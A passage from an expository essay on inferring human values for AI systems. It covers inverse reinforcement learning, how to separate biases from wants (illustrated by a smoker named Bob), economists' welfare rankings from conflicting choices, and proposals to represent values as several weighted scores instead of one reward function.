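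However, a consistency rule can show that two choices conflict without showing which is wrong. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. The median was $3.12 among those choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 among those who already had a mug and could sell it. A student who agreed that the two figures should match could raise the first or lower the second.

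Infante and colleagues think that economists who try to correct such choices imagine an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. Nobody has described how this agent thinks, or shown that it would have a settled price for a mug. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. Price alone determines which tariff is better, whatever the buyer thinks of them, but there is no such ranking for mugs and snacks.

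In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both should come from the same wants and beliefs, so a difference between the two points to a bias. For example, people tend to act more impatiently than they approve of. Martin expects this comparison to reduce the assumptions an observer needs but not eliminate them. In Bob's case, an observer would still have to decide whether addiction distorts his smoking or a wish to please his doctor distorts what he says about it.

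### The assumptions people share

Armstrong considers starting from the assumptions people already make when they interpret one another. Programmers would supply a few labels, for example that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. These labels contain little information, but the hope is that they would give the machine a rough definition of a preference, so that it could learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias.

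*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that it might be enough to tell a machine that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. According to the paper, this would probably get much closer to the right assumptions than other approaches, though not exactly to them.

Without the labels, psychology papers would be just another record of behaviour. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational could process a thousand papers on bias and infer only that psychologists prefer to write such papers.

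Armstrong also describes a pessimistic scenario, in which the brain mixes wants and biases too thoroughly for a few examples to separate them. He has argued that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and he notes that the moral wish for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. In this scenario, a machine would go wrong soon after it moved beyond the labelled examples, and more examples would only postpone the errors. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories would be badly defined.

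People are fairly good at inferring what others want, so engineers might try to copy the part of the brain that does this. But that part may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, and finding it may require the same understanding of people that engineers hoped to gain by copying it.

Language models have made the optimistic scenario more plausible since 2020. GPT-3 already treated Kasparov's bad move as a mistake, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may capture roughly what many evaluative words mean. But a model trained on what people write will also learn their disagreements, including the one about Bob.

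### Evidence from the brain

Some wants may never show in behaviour because people suppress them, which is a reason to look at the brain as well. Bernheim and Rangel would use brain evidence only to decide which choices to trust. They imagine a man who picks one option when someone describes the choice aloud and another when part of the description is written. If a scan shows damage to the part of his brain that processes what he sees, the choice he made after the spoken description is the better guide to what he wants.

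They treat addiction in the same way. One brain system learns which cues predict a reward, and they cite evidence that repeated use of an addictive drug makes it malfunction around cues linked to the drug. If the sight of an ashtray makes Bob smoke, he is acting on a faulty prediction. An observer should look instead at what he chooses when no such cues are around, such as whether he would commit in advance to quitting.

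Choices made away from the drug can be faulty too. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a study that asked heroin addicts what they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were not craving when asked offered significantly less than those who were, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings when they are not feeling them. Bob might therefore commit to quitting because he has forgotten how hard it is.

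The need for a rule for inferring wants from brain activity is less of a problem for Bernheim and Rangel, because they only have to know whether a person took in the information in front of him.

### Letting deliberation define the answer

Christiano would use a model of how a person behaves to guide a process of deliberation, and define what she values by the conclusion it reaches, rather than look for hidden wants. This approach does not need to assume, as people who trust reflection usually do, that deliberation uncovers an answer that was already there. It also needs no list of human errors, because the person corrects her own as she deliberates. Bob's helper might predict what he would conclude after reading the medical evidence, talking to former smokers and spending a month without cigarettes, and then act on that conclusion.

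However, someone has to design the process, and Bob might reach a different conclusion after a month without cigarettes than after a month with an unlimited supply. Spizzirri (2026) raises this objection in *The Specification Trap* against philosophers who hold that rational procedures construct moral truths. These philosophers disagree about the procedure, and no data on behaviour can show which of them is right.

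Designers may not need the whole answer. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested correcting only the human limitations that matter for catastrophes. A machine built this way might be unable to predict whether someone would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, but it might still avoid taking power away from her.

### How economists handle conflicting choices

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel rank options directly from people's choices, without trying to find the preferences behind them. They rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

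Suppose one student gave both median answers about the mug. Whether or not she already had the mug, she would choose any amount above $7.12 over it, and would choose it over any amount below $3.12. Between those figures, her choice depends on whether the experimenter has already given her the mug, so Bernheim and Rangel would not rank the mug against the money.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a circle, even if a guest's choices do. Suppose she picks pie over cake, cake over ice cream, and ice cream over pie, but picks pie when all three are offered. Pie then ranks above cake and cake above ice cream, but neither pie nor ice cream ranks above the other. Pie is the only dessert with nothing ranked above it. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

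This respect for choice is a drawback in Bob's case. If he always takes the cigarette, smoking ranks above not smoking, and if he sometimes refuses, neither ranks above the other. To reach any other conclusion, an observer must disregard some of his choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when a person has misunderstood the options. They define a mistake as a choice that is made under such a misunderstanding and conflicts with choices made elsewhere. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right.

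Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, try to infer wants and mistakes together. They begin with a choice where what the person wants is obvious, such as more money, and use it to infer what the person believes. They then compare that belief with the facts. If it is false, they look for a general theory of the error and use it to interpret choices where the want is less obvious.

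For example, a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance. She bets on tails. She might enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, but it is far more likely that she thinks the run has raised the chance of tails, an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

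Now suppose that, after a run of heads, she can choose between two bets on the next flip. The first gives her four apples for heads or four oranges for tails. The second gives her five oranges for heads or five apples for tails. She takes the first. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must like oranges better. An observer who insisted that she was rational would have to suppose that her taste in fruit depended on the coin, and would not learn which fruit she prefers.

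An observer could use the same method with Bob, offering him bets on how many smokers develop lung disease, or on whether he would be smoking again a year after treatment. Inaccurate bets would suggest that false beliefs keep him smoking. If he bet accurately and still smoked, the observer could rule out those beliefs but would not know whether he valued smoking.

Critics worry that economists who look for mistakes in people's choices will impose their own values. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that every theory of welfare relies on assumptions that choices cannot test. For example, a woman might always choose cake over a painful death, yet be happiest if someone forced the death on her. Her choices could not refute this, because they only show what she picks when she has a choice, so economists rule it out by common sense.

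Another, more realistic example is someone who eats candy when she has both candy and an apple. She might be happier with only the apple, because resisting the candy is unpleasant. But she might never put the candy out of reach, since that would mean admitting she is weak.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to reading preferences directly from choices. He thinks that what economists call a preference is a person's ranking of her options based on everything that matters to her, and that this ranking leads to a choice only when combined with her beliefs. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as another player's move in a game.

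Hausman also distinguishes preferring something from being better off with it. A voter may want one party to control the Senate while knowing that the result will not affect her. On this account, Bob may prefer to smoke, all things considered, and be worse off for it. A helper would then need to decide whether to serve his preferences or his welfare.

### One reward function or several values

Even if everyone agreed on which of a person's wants count, a reward function might be the wrong way to record them, because some wants depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a guest has promised the last slice of pie to her brother. The table looks the same whether or not she made the promise, so a reward function based only on what is on the table cannot show why she leaves the slice alone. Designers can fix this by making the promise part of the state, but they have to know in advance which parts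 of the past matter.

Giving each option a single number also means that any two options must be ranked or tied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 on one side should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Designers could represent such a person with a separate number for each value, or with ranges instead of exact numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any replacement must be too.

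They also complain more broadly that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that, because preferences omit these reasons, a model of a person who respects a social norm has to give her a private reward for following it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges each option by several standards, such as whether it is healthy or kind, then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, then acts. A helper that knew her standards could better predict what she would think of an option new to her.

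They conclude that, outside narrow tasks, an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than satisfy one person's preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A good assistant might buy cigarettes when Bob asked but never suggest them. The assistant would not have to work out what Bob really wants, but the people negotiating the standards would have to decide how to treat smokers like him.

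*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* still represents values as numbers, but also records how they depend on one another. An outcome's value is the value the person places on it for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Vaccination is then worth −1 − (−4) = 3 to her, even if she doesn't care about it for its own sake. A system that recorded only the 3, and not its dependence on flu, would keep booking vaccinations for her after flu had disappeared.

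Ordinary IRL can handle Miriam if its states include flu, so recording these links helps mainly in situations that nobody has listed. When someone smokes only because he wrongly thinks it harmless, a machine could serve the want he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts. The paper leaves open which it should serve.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the reward function into several named values. A program first learns what each value means in a given setting from experts' judgements of which options serve that value better. It then infers how much weight each person gives to each value from their choices, such as a driver's choice between two routes.

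| Route | Score for saving time | Score for sustainability | Total if time counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver takes the motorway because it saves so much fuel, even though she cares more about time than sustainability. She would switch to the city route if she gave time more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. The weights are easier to understand than a single reward, but they depend on the units of the scores, so saying that time "counts double" means little without those units.

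The researchers tested the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a network based on Shanghai's roads. They assume that people understand the values roughly the same way, combine them by adding weighted scores, and choose rationally. The method would therefore overestimate how much a driver cares about time if she took the city route out of habit. Adding weighted scores also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, which the woman choosing between countries might deny.

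### Whether IRL derives an "ought" from an "is"

Spizzirri applies Hume's argument to value learning and holds that no amount of data about what people choose can show what they ought to choose.

One answer is that IRL only infers facts about what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats values as psychological facts, so inferring them from behaviour means inferring one "is" from another. Designers introduce the "ought" when they decide that a machine should serve those values, as they do in an assistance game. They can defend that decision on moral grounds without claiming to have found it in the data.

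Spizzirri considers a version of this answer, in which designers assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details. He replies that assuming that people have a utility function is itself a normative commitment. He also thinks the assumption is false, because he accepts Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A machine could keep a separate score for each value, but whenever it acted it would have to weigh them, choose arbitrarily or ask someone. Spizzirri thinks asking every time would be impractical.

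Berlin's view is influential but contested, and people who accept it still manage to act. A machine that asked only about hard cases would be in much the same position as a conscientious human assistant.

Spizzirri is more sympathetic to the suggestion that machines should keep updating what they have learned. He calls it the right direction, but objects that current systems still pursue a fixed target between updates. He would prefer a system whose concept of what values are could also change as it dealt with people, though he says it is an open question whether anyone can build one.

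The defenders' answer is right about the inference itself if there is one psychological fact to find. In Bob's case there are at least two, since he craves cigarettes and may also wish he didn't. A good enough psychologist could measure both, but designers would still have to decide which want the machine should serve.
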